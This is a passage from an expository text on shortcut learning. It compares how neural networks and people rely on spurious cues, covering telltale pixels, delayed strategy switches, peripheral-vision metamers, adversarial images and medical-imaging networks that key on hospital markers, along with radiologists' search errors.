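Two networks pretrained on ImageNet classified new pictures almost perfectly when the pictures contained a pixel typical of their category. When the pixel was typical of another category, accuracy was at or below chance. With no such pixel, accuracy was near chance, although one network, ResNet-101, did somewhat better. Several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this pattern.

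The researchers replaced a network's first layer with fixed filters that imitate edge-detecting cells in the early visual cortex. The network then relied less on the pixel, though its overall performance also fell. A built-in limit can evidently protect a learner from a shortcut by making the cue less available. The team didn't test people on these pictures, but the pixel is almost invisible to the naked eye.

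Earlier learning gave no such protection in Malhotra and Bowers's *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (2019). They first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so that it had to learn about the objects themselves. They then continued training on the same photographs with an added pixel that indicated the category. By the end, the network had lost most of what it had learned about the objects. It got nearly 100% right with the correct pixel, 0% with another category's pixel and close to chance with no pixel.

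In another of their experiments, only three of the ten categories had a telltale pixel. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs themselves, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied entirely on the pixel for the three that had one.

### A colour cue that appears halfway through

People can also be given a new cue after they have learned a task without it. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, introduced such a cue without announcing it. Each trial showed a cloud of moving dots, all orange or all purple, for up to two seconds. People had to press one of two keys and learned by trial and error that the correct key depended on the direction of motion. At first the colour was random.

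On the hardest trials, 5% of the dots moved in a consistent direction, and on the easiest 45% did. People got about 60% right on the two hardest levels and 91% on the easiest. After 400 trials, the colour began to match the correct key every time, so anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and answer every trial easily. After another 400 trials, the experimenters asked people about the colour and told them to use it.

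The team analysed data from 99 people after excluding another 96 who did not learn the motion task well enough, so the results come from people who were fairly good at the original method.

To identify sudden improvements, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They compared the steepest slope of each curve with the steepest slopes for 20 people for whom colour never became useful. By this measure, 49 of the 99 improved more abruptly than anyone in the comparison group. In a questionnaire, 39 of those 49 said they had used colour, as did 18 of the other 50.

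On average, people switched to using colour 130 trials after it became useful, but the delay varied widely. Accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62% in the 50 trials before a switch to 83% in the 50 after it, and response times fell from 972 to 819 milliseconds. Colour therefore helped people respond faster and more accurately, yet about half of them showed no sudden switch to it. In additional experiments, people also switched when they got no feedback on the hardest trials, or when those trials appeared only late in the session.

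### How a penalty can hold a cue back

Psychologists have often explained sudden insights by a special process, separate from gradual learning. Löwe and colleagues asked whether gradual learning could produce the same behaviour. They trained 99 very small networks on a simplified version of the task, with one number for motion, $x_m$, and one for colour, $x_c$. Each network multiplied each input by a weight $w$ and a gate $g$, added the results and answered according to the sign of the total. Training reduced this loss:

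$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta - y)^2 + \lambda\,(|g_m| + |g_c|)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and $\eta$ is a little random noise. The first part measures the error. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases with the absolute size of the network's gates, with $\lambda$ set to 0.07. The penalty does not apply to the weights.

Apart from noise, each trial changes the colour gate by

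$$\Delta g_c = \alpha\,\big[x_c w_c\,(y - f) - \lambda\,\text{sign}(g_c)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the total before the network takes its sign. While colour is random, the first term gives no consistent reason to open the gate, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The colour weight is free to drift, because the team added noise to every update. With the gate almost closed, this drift has hardly any effect on the network's answers.

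Once colour predicts the answer, the first term starts to push the gate open, and the push is stronger the further the colour weight $w_c$ has drifted from zero. The colour input was about 0.22 in size. If motion leaves half of the answer unexplained, so that $y - f$ is about 0.5 in size, the push exceeds the penalty only when $0.22 \times |w_c| \times 0.5$ is greater than 0.07, which requires $|w_c|$ to be above about 0.64. This rough calculation ignores noise, but it fits the simulations. When colour became useful, the average size of the colour weight was 1.2 in networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the others.

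The switch is sudden because the gate and the weight each grow faster as the other gets larger. As the network relies more on colour, less error is left for motion to correct, and the penalty starts to close the motion gate. By the end, the average colour gate in the switching networks was 0.7 and the average motion gate had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

The hidden weights that Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge" contain no information about colour before it becomes useful. They are accumulated noise that happens to make later learning faster. When the team gave new networks weights as large as those of the switching networks, the share that made an abrupt switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

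That 46.5% is 46 of the 99 networks, close to the 49 of 99 people who switched. The networks also switched after varied delays, averaging 175 trials. But the share depends on the settings. With a larger penalty, fewer networks switched, and they switched later. None switched without noise in the updates, and all of them did with enough noise. The researchers chose the size of the penalty arbitrarily, so the close match is not strong evidence that people learn in this way.

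The type of penalty matters too. An L2 penalty pulls on each gate in proportion to its size, so at a gate of 0.01 the pull is a hundredth of the L1 pull and does little to keep the gate nearly closed. Networks with an L2 penalty also improved abruptly, but neither they nor networks without a penalty showed the human pattern, in which only some individuals switch and the delays vary widely. Both kinds did better on the task than the L1 networks because they started using colour sooner.

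The team also tried a network with a hidden layer of 48 units and an L1 penalty on its gates. Only 18% of these networks switched abruptly, after varied delays. The experiments show that gradual learning can produce sudden, delayed switches in some learners and not in others, without a separate process for insight. They don't show whether the brain applies anything like an L1 penalty. If it does, the penalty would discourage people from letting another feature influence their answers, even when that feature is easy to see.

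### Noticing a cue and leaving it unused

Finding a cue and using it can be separate steps for people. *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change* (Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which some people could report that colour matched position but had not used colour to answer. In the paper's own first experiment, the researchers told people to press one of four keys according to which corner of a frame a cluster of squares was nearest. They did not mention that, after the first two blocks of trials, each corner had its own main colour.

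To see who was using colour, the experimenters sometimes put the cluster exactly in the middle of the frame, so that its position didn't indicate the answer. Guessing would match the colour 25% of the time. The average match rate rose gradually to more than 50%, although individuals tended to change abruptly and at different times. Of 42 people, 69% came to use all four colours and 17% used none.

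Among the people the experimenters interviewed in this group, everyone who used colour could name all four pairings, and nobody else could. So people who notice a cue but don't use it may be less common when there are more pairings to learn.

In the last part of the experiment, colour and position pointed to different answers. People followed position, as instructed, in 70% of these trials and colour in 24%. Some followed colour almost every time, apparently without noticing the conflict. Others used colour only when the position was unclear, which avoids most of the harm a shortcut can cause. Even when people answered by position, a conflicting colour slowed them by 29 milliseconds on average.

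A second experiment suggests that people decide to use colour in general rather than building up a separate habit for each colour. Two colours appeared three times as often as the other two. Among 20 people who clearly came to use colour, the frequent colours began to affect answers after about 151 appearances and the rare ones after about 57. Both changes came at about the same point in the session, as we would expect if people had discovered a rule and applied it to every colour.

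Children and adults found such a cue at similar rates in *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* (Schuck, Li and colleagues, 2022). Children might be expected to find it more often because they are worse at ignoring distractions. In a version of the task with two colours and two keys, about 28% of 47 children aged eight to ten came to use colour, as did 28% of 39 adults. The children made far more errors in the main task and did worse on a test of working memory, so finding the cue doesn't seem to depend much on accuracy or working memory. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the age groups.

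Some people also seem to have noticed the cue without using it. On the questionnaire, 39% of the adults said they had discovered the colour rule, but only 24% said they had used it. Their instructions gave them a method that worked, and nothing suggested they should look for another.

Unlike the people trying to learn the segment cue, these participants benefited from a hint. After eight blocks, the experimenters told them that colour and the correct key went together, without saying how. In the first of the study's two experiments, the children's average error rate fell from 25.3% to 10.5% after the hint, and the adults' from 7.7% to 2.6%. These figures exclude seven people who performed no better than chance after the hint. The rule involved only two colours, and most of the others found it easy to learn and use once they knew to look for it.

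## Brief glimpses and peripheral vision

The people who failed to learn the coloured segment had a clear view of every picture. Experimenters can make pictures harder to see by showing them for less than a tenth of a second or away from the centre of gaze. If people normally avoid shortcuts because they get a good look, they should behave more like networks under these conditions. People still followed shape nearly every time after seeing a picture for 200 milliseconds, so short viewing alone doesn't make them rely on texture, but it may have subtler effects.

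### What the edge of vision loses

People see fine detail only in the fovea, the central one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. Resolution falls steadily outside it, and the brain devotes fewer resources to the periphery. *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision* describes one influential view, that the brain saves a lot of resources by compressing peripheral input.

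Crowding limits peripheral vision more than blur does. A letter that is easy to identify on its own becomes hard to identify when other letters surround it. Keshvari and Rosenholtz, in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, point out that if only the decline in sharpness mattered, a person could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. By a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, objects interfere with each other over about half their distance from the centre of gaze, so neighbours up to about 5 degrees away can interfere with a letter 10 degrees out.

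Ruth Rosenholtz's laboratory has argued since 2007 that this happens because peripheral vision keeps statistics about each region rather than its exact layout. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, she describes a model that first filters the image for edges of different orientations and sizes, much as cells do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It then multiplies the responses of pairs of filters at each point and averages the products, much as style transfer does to capture elephant skin. The main difference is that style transfer combines the products over the whole picture, while the model averages them separately over many overlapping regions, which get larger further from the centre of gaze. For a region full of letters, the statistics record that vertical strokes often occur beside horizontal ones, but not which strokes belong to which letter.

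Such averaging should help with some tasks and hurt with others, and *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* reports both effects. When the experimenters enlarged patches of texture in the periphery, people got better at telling different textures apart but worse at telling apart two samples of the same texture. A larger region gives a better estimate of a texture's average, which helps distinguish different textures, but two samples of the same texture have nearly equal averages.

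### Different pictures that look alike

If the brain keeps only these statistics, two pictures that share them should look identical, however much their pixels differ. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. The idea comes from colour vision, where a mixture of wavelengths can look exactly like a single wavelength.

Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli tested this in 2011. For each photograph, a program adjusted the pixels of new pictures until their statistics matched the photograph's in every region. A scale factor $s$ set the size of the regions:

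$$\text{diameter of region} = s \times \text{distance from the centre of gaze}$$

People could not tell two such pictures apart until $s$ exceeded about 0.5. This value agrees with Bouma's law and with the size of the regions that cells in V2, the next visual area, respond to. Many researchers took the result to mean that the statistics capture what people see in the periphery.

But people in that experiment only compared synthetic pictures with each other and never saw the original photographs. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with two patches of random noise that match a photograph's average brightness and contrast. The patches look like each other but nothing like the photograph.

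Wallis and colleagues therefore showed eight people three pictures one after another, two of them identical, and asked for the odd one out. Everyone scored well above chance when comparing a photograph with a synthetic version at a scale of 0.5. Synthetic versions became indistinguishable from the original at a scale of about 0.36 for pictures dominated by grass, gravel or fur, and about 0.22 for pictures with faces, text or buildings. Two photographs were easy to tell from their synthetic versions even at 0.25, the smallest scale the team could produce, so the true limit may be lower.

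In a second experiment, the team replaced a circular patch of the picture, six degrees from the centre of gaze, with a matching texture. Four people hardly noticed patches almost five degrees in radius over textured areas, but readily noticed large patches over objects or edges. The content of the picture shouldn't have mattered if peripheral vision turned everything into texture.

Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, confirm that the result depends heavily on which pictures are compared. They used simpler statistics, namely brightness and the strength of edges and stripes at various sizes. People could tell photographs from synthetic pictures at scales above about 0.06, but could tell two synthetic pictures apart only above about 0.25. The team attributes this difference to the program starting from random noise each time, so that its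 pictures all came from a small, similar-looking part of the possible matches. Unlike Wallis and colleagues, they found that the limit varied little between photographs, although larger distortions were much easier to see in some photographs than in others.

The statistics therefore don't reproduce how a scene looks, at least with regions as large as Freeman and Simoncelli proposed. They may still explain what people can do with peripheral vision. Rosenholtz's group found that how well people do on synthetic pictures seen directly predicts how well they do on the originals seen in the periphery. Wallis and colleagues accept this evidence but suspect that the brain also groups edges into objects, a step the models leave out.

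### Networks that ignore arrangement

BagNets lose much more of an image's layout. A BagNet scores how strongly each small patch of an image supports each label, then averages these scores over the image (Brendel and Bethge, 2019, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*). Moving the patches around would not change the average. Five separate wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

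BagNets matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels. They often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch one tend to hold it up for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with a texture program that keeps local features but not their positions. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They say people find many of these pictures very hard to recognise, but they give no human scores. The program preserves the kind of features that VGG-16 computes, which favours the network.

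BagNets and peripheral vision both discard layout, but at nearly opposite scales. A BagNet uses sharp detail within each patch but ignores where the patches are, while peripheral vision, according to the statistical account, preserves the position of each region but loses the layout inside it. Ignoring layout did not save any computation. BagNets processed about 155 pictures a second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50, because they shrink the picture less as it passes through their layers.

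### Features that predict well but break easily

A picture can also mislead a network without any visible change to its parts. To make such an adversarial image, a program uses the same arithmetic as training but changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \log P(\text{target} \mid x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\alpha$ is a small step and $P(\text{target} \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives the wrong label. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes this label more likely. The clip keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

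In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these changes work because networks use features that predict the label well but are fragile. To see how a feature can be both, suppose a faint pattern covers every picture, with an average strength of +1 brightness level in cats and −1 in dogs, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The pattern's sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. But changing every pixel by 2 levels, in the direction that weakens the pattern, moves a typical cat from +1 to −1, and the sign then gives the wrong label 97.7% of the time.

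Such a rule is a shortcut, because designers want a classifier to withstand changes that small. But it works on new photographs, so it isn't a product of overfitting. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this would also explain why an image made to mislead one network often misleads another. If the pattern is present in photographs, networks with different designs and training sets can all learn it. This explanation has rivals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for example, attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units to represent them separately.

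### Showing these pictures to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also affect people. They altered photographs to make ten networks confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. They blurred the edges of the pictures, as the eye does, to give the networks a view more like a person's. With $\epsilon$, the limit on how much each pixel could change, set to 32, the changes were visible but too small to alter how a person with plenty of time would label the object.

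Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and chose between the two categories. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the same change added upside down. The flipped change was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and it hardly affected the networks. People made more errors with the original change than with the flipped one.

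The change might simply have hidden important details. In another condition, the team altered pictures of unrelated things, so that people might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. People chose the animal the change was meant to suggest more often than chance would predict. The effect was clear in their fastest answers but not in their slowest. Thinking longer may have helped them resist the change, or they may have answered faster when it worked well on them.

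Elsayed and colleagues concluded that these images mislead people only when time is short. A later control test makes that less certain. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in altered images. Participants' error rate was still 4.6 percentage points higher with the unflipped change than with the flipped one. The team suspects that such large changes partly hide the animal.

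Their main experiments therefore used much smaller changes, with $\epsilon$ between 2 and 16, and no time limit. In one, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph. For example, both might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". On some trials people had to say which looked more like a cat, and on others, more like a truck. People gave different answers about the same pair depending on the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

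The table compares people with networks that played no part in making the images.

| Test | Largest change ($\epsilon$) | Viewing time | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped change | misled 57–89% of the time, against at most 1.5% with the flipped change |
| Naming cats and dogs | 32 | unlimited | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the flipped change | not tested |
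| Choosing between two versions | 2 | unlimited | 52% chose as intended (chance 50%) | 85.3% chose as intended |

In the last test, the change moved people 2 points from chance and the network 35 points. Some people were probably not paying attention, which would shrink their average effect, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The effect on people grew with stronger changes and averaged 5 to 7 points across all four strengths. People still made few errors when asked to name the object in a single altered picture.

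The small effect depends on how the networks work. In a further experiment, people preferred images made with vision transformers to images made with convolutional networks, by roughly 61% to 39%. The transformers had a slightly higher shape bias, and their changes tended to follow edges in the photograph. So people seem to respond to adversarial changes partly because some of these changes alter contours, which people use anyway.

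### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report what looks like much closer agreement between people and machines. They used patterns that a program had evolved until AlexNet confidently labelled them as objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled a bagel. People saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a random one, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of people did better than chance.

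That second figure is a poor measure of how often people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a person needed only two matches in 48 pictures to count as better than chance, and that about 45% of blindfolded people would pass by the same scoring. On average, people matched the network on 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

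Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels more plausible. For one pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network called a volcano, people chose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. With new static-like images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, people did no better than chance. People seem to have used colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the networks picked one label out of 1,000 with high confidence.

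Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, but a standard classifier has to give some label, so its output can't distinguish the two. The researchers asked people what the pictures resembled, or what a machine would call them, so their results can't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

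The two teams also disagree about why people ignore many adversarial changes. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the eye may fail to register the smallest ones. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object changes colour or pose, which people see clearly. Both explanations probably apply to some images. The 52% result shows that the eye can register changes of even 2 brightness levels, but that they have very little influence on what people decide.

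### What a second look provides

People and networks can both get a lot of information from local patterns without a precise layout, and both respond to some of the same faint changes to an image. The resemblance is closest in peripheral vision, where people can miss large distortions of texture. It is weaker when people see an image only briefly, and none of these experiments shows people ignoring the object in favor of a fragile pattern as readily as networks do.

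More time can help a person in two ways, the first of which is further processing of the same glimpse. Signals in the visual cortex travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this may protect people from adversarial images. They also suggest that people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that nobody can compute without access to a brain. Networks with such feedback resist adversarial images somewhat better, according to research that Veerabadran and colleagues review, but so do networks trained on more pictures or on several tasks at once. Processing time is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and networks.

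The other way is to move the eyes, which provides new information. Later stages of vision cannot recover detail that an earlier stage has discarded, so if the brain kept only a region's averages, thinking cannot restore its layout. A viewer looking at the centre of one of Broderick and colleagues' synthetic pictures may find it identical to the photograph, then see obvious distortions on looking directly at its edge. Shifting attention without moving the eyes seems to help much less. Wallis and colleagues found little evidence that telling people where to attend helped them spot synthetic pictures.

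A feature that is unavailable at the edge of vision can therefore become easy to use after one eye movement. But each look takes time, and someone who stops early, as a radiologist searching a scan may, has only the averages from peripheral vision for the places they never looked at directly.

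## Medical scans read by networks and by radiologists

Most of the people in the experiments described so far had no special training for the task. Radiologists train for years to read medical scans, learning which signs indicate a disease and why. Researchers have trained networks to read the same scans, so radiology offers a comparison between trained networks and trained people on real work.

Studies of these networks usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one patient with the disease and one without it, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the network gives the sick patient the higher score, with ties counting as half:

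$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sick}} > s_{\text{well}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{sick}} = s_{\text{well}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

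The network recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, where its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The score of 0.931, which makes the network look worse in Indiana, comes from mixing the two groups. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861. If we randomly pair a sick patient with a healthy one, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH about 73% of the time, and the rule ranks them correctly. In nearly all the other pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie.

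The network could use this rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the picture also indicated the hospital. Using data from a single hospital might not solve the problem, because a network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without a mistake. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

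To test whether networks use such differences, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
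| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the training hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise. Still, the gap between the two AUCs was statistically significant in all four unequal sets and almost zero in the equal one.

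### Covid-19 and the position of the shoulders

Several early Covid-19 detectors learned from data in which the source of an X-ray perfectly predicted whether the patient had Covid-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on this kind of data. Their 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients came from scientific articles and websites, while all the X-rays without Covid-19 came from the NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

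The team used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the shoulders. The researchers then edited X-rays to test these features. When they replaced the marker on a Covid-negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the model's odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold. Only 4 of 1,000 random patch swaps had a larger effect. In positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to be in the top corners, and moving them there in another negative X-ray multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual pictures, so they show how strongly these features can affect the answer but not how often they decide a diagnosis.

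Testing at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. In both the American and Spanish data, patients' positions differed in a similar way between positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use position and still do fairly well on both. Zech and colleagues note that a network might also learn to detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube doctors use to treat it. This could work at many hospitals, but the network would miss patients who arrive at the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube.

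Careful data collection can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the correct label in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Hiding the lungs

If a network relies on clues outside the lungs, it should still work when the lungs are hidden. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tested this for five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish dataset. They trained some networks on full X-rays, some on X-rays with the lungs blacked out and some on the lungs alone. Blacking out only the lungs left the heart visible, so they also blacked out a whole rectangle around the lungs.

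Networks trained only on the area outside the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia. Networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs. But on American X-rays, the networks trained outside the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, so most of what they had learned was specific to the Spanish data.

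A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at some of the same masked pictures. With the lungs hidden, the resident found 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. This was a small test with one reader, but it suggests that the networks were using information a radiologist would not recognise as a sign of disease.

The team also tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Hiding the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of glaucoma, brought the AUC close to chance, as it should. But a network trained on the disc alone separated the two groups perfectly once the team slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of them, which shows that a network given only the right region can still use the wrong feature.

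All these networks had the same convolutional design. Sourget and colleagues note that researchers had used only natural images to test how well transformers and vision-language models resist shortcuts, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to newer medical models.

### Blurring mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, compared radiologists and networks directly on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They removed fine detail with a low-pass filter and measured how much each reader's answers changed. The filter breaks a picture into waves, as in the simulations of infant vision, and multiplies the strength of each wave by

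$$M = e^{-D^2/(2D_0^2)}$$

where $D$ is the number of waves per millimetre of breast and $D_0$ sets the strength of the filter. A wave with $D$ equal to $D_0$ keeps 61% of its strength, and one twice as fine keeps 14%. Lowering $D_0$ therefore blurs the picture more.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, each at one of nine filter levels chosen at random, including no blur. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, because seeing it at several levels would have affected their answers. The networks read every exam at every level. To make up for the radiologists' missing combinations, the team modelled the probability that a reader reports cancer as

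$$P(\text{reports cancer}) = \sigma(b + \mu + \gamma + \nu)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The term $b$ depends on the type of lesion, $\mu$ on the particular exam and $\nu$ on the reader. That leaves $\gamma$, the effect of a given amount of blur on a given type of lesion. If $\gamma$ is negative, blur makes readers less likely to report cancer.

The team analysed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to enlarge to see. Soft tissue lesions include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue, and radiologists judge them from a larger area.

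Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting cancerous microcalcifications. It removes the specks, so this result can't show whether radiologists and networks use different features. With soft tissue lesions, blur hardly affected the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancer from other cases. When the team combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur.

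The networks had never seen blurred mammograms, so the team trained new networks on blurred images. These separated soft tissue cancers about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The fine detail was therefore not necessary for the task, but networks came to depend on it when it was available.

Much of the fine detail that the networks relied on was in places that radiologists did not find suspicious. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions in each picture from 120 exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions hurt the networks about as much as blurring the whole picture.

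This is good evidence that the networks and radiologists used different features, although the data included only 30 cancerous soft tissue lesions. It is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the team did not test whether the detail stops predicting cancer at other hospitals. The detail might even include a real sign of cancer that radiologists don't know about.

### Stopping after the first finding

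Radiologists make different kinds of mistakes. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible when someone looks at the earlier images again. One reason is that finding one abnormality makes a radiologist more likely to miss another in the same scan. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that this accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading errors.

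Radiologists named the effect "satisfaction of search" because they thought people stop looking once they have found something. The first tests did not support this. When researchers added an obvious artificial nodule to chest X-rays, radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities but spent as long on each X-ray as before. Total time can hide early stopping, though. In a later experiment with CT scans, which consist of many slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

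Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested early stopping in visual search with pictures of forests. Each picture contained a faint face that was fairly easy to see, one that was hard to see, both or neither. Sixty untrained people and a smaller group of radiologists had to average 30 seconds or less per picture. Both groups missed the harder face more often when the easier one was also present, and the effect was largest in people who stopped soonest after finding the first face.

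Adamo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which search time after the first find predicted misses even when the researchers accounted for how well each person sustained attention. General inattention therefore may not fully explain why people who stop early miss more targets. Causes other than stopping early probably contribute too. After finding one target, people may look for more of the same kind, or the first may take up working memory. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it.

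People can also miss something they have looked at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it, so a longer search might not have helped them.

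Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to notice unexpected medical findings. A gorilla is not a medical finding, so the test is unfair in one way. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments with more realistic surprises, such as a large breast mass in a scan taken for another purpose. A network trained only to mark nodules could not report a gorilla either.

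### Missing cancers because they are rare

In breast screening, only about 3 exams in 1,000 show cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this rarity causes radiologists to miss cancers. Over nine months, they slipped 50 exams with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at one hospital. This raised the share of exams with cancer only to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 exams in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

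The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. The settings differed in other ways, but the researchers argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

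Some reluctance to report rare things is reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in breasts with cancer as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a breast with the shadow has a 95% chance of having cancer if half of the breasts examined do, but only a 17% chance if 1% do. But missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary second exam, so even a 17% chance may be enough reason to call the patient back.

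Haste may also contribute to misses. In laboratory searches, people answer faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that they can correct many of their misses if given the chance. Haste probably explains less in a clinic, where a radiologist can look at the scan again before writing the report.

### Context that doctors use too

A network applies its calculations to the whole image, however many abnormalities there are and however rare they are, so it can be useful even when it is less accurate than a person. In *Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists*, a network found 86% of the aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in brain scans, and an experienced neuroradiologist found 91%. But the neuroradiologist missed 11 additional aneurysms, most likely through satisfaction of search, the tendency to overlook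 further abnormalities after finding one. The network found 8 of those 11.

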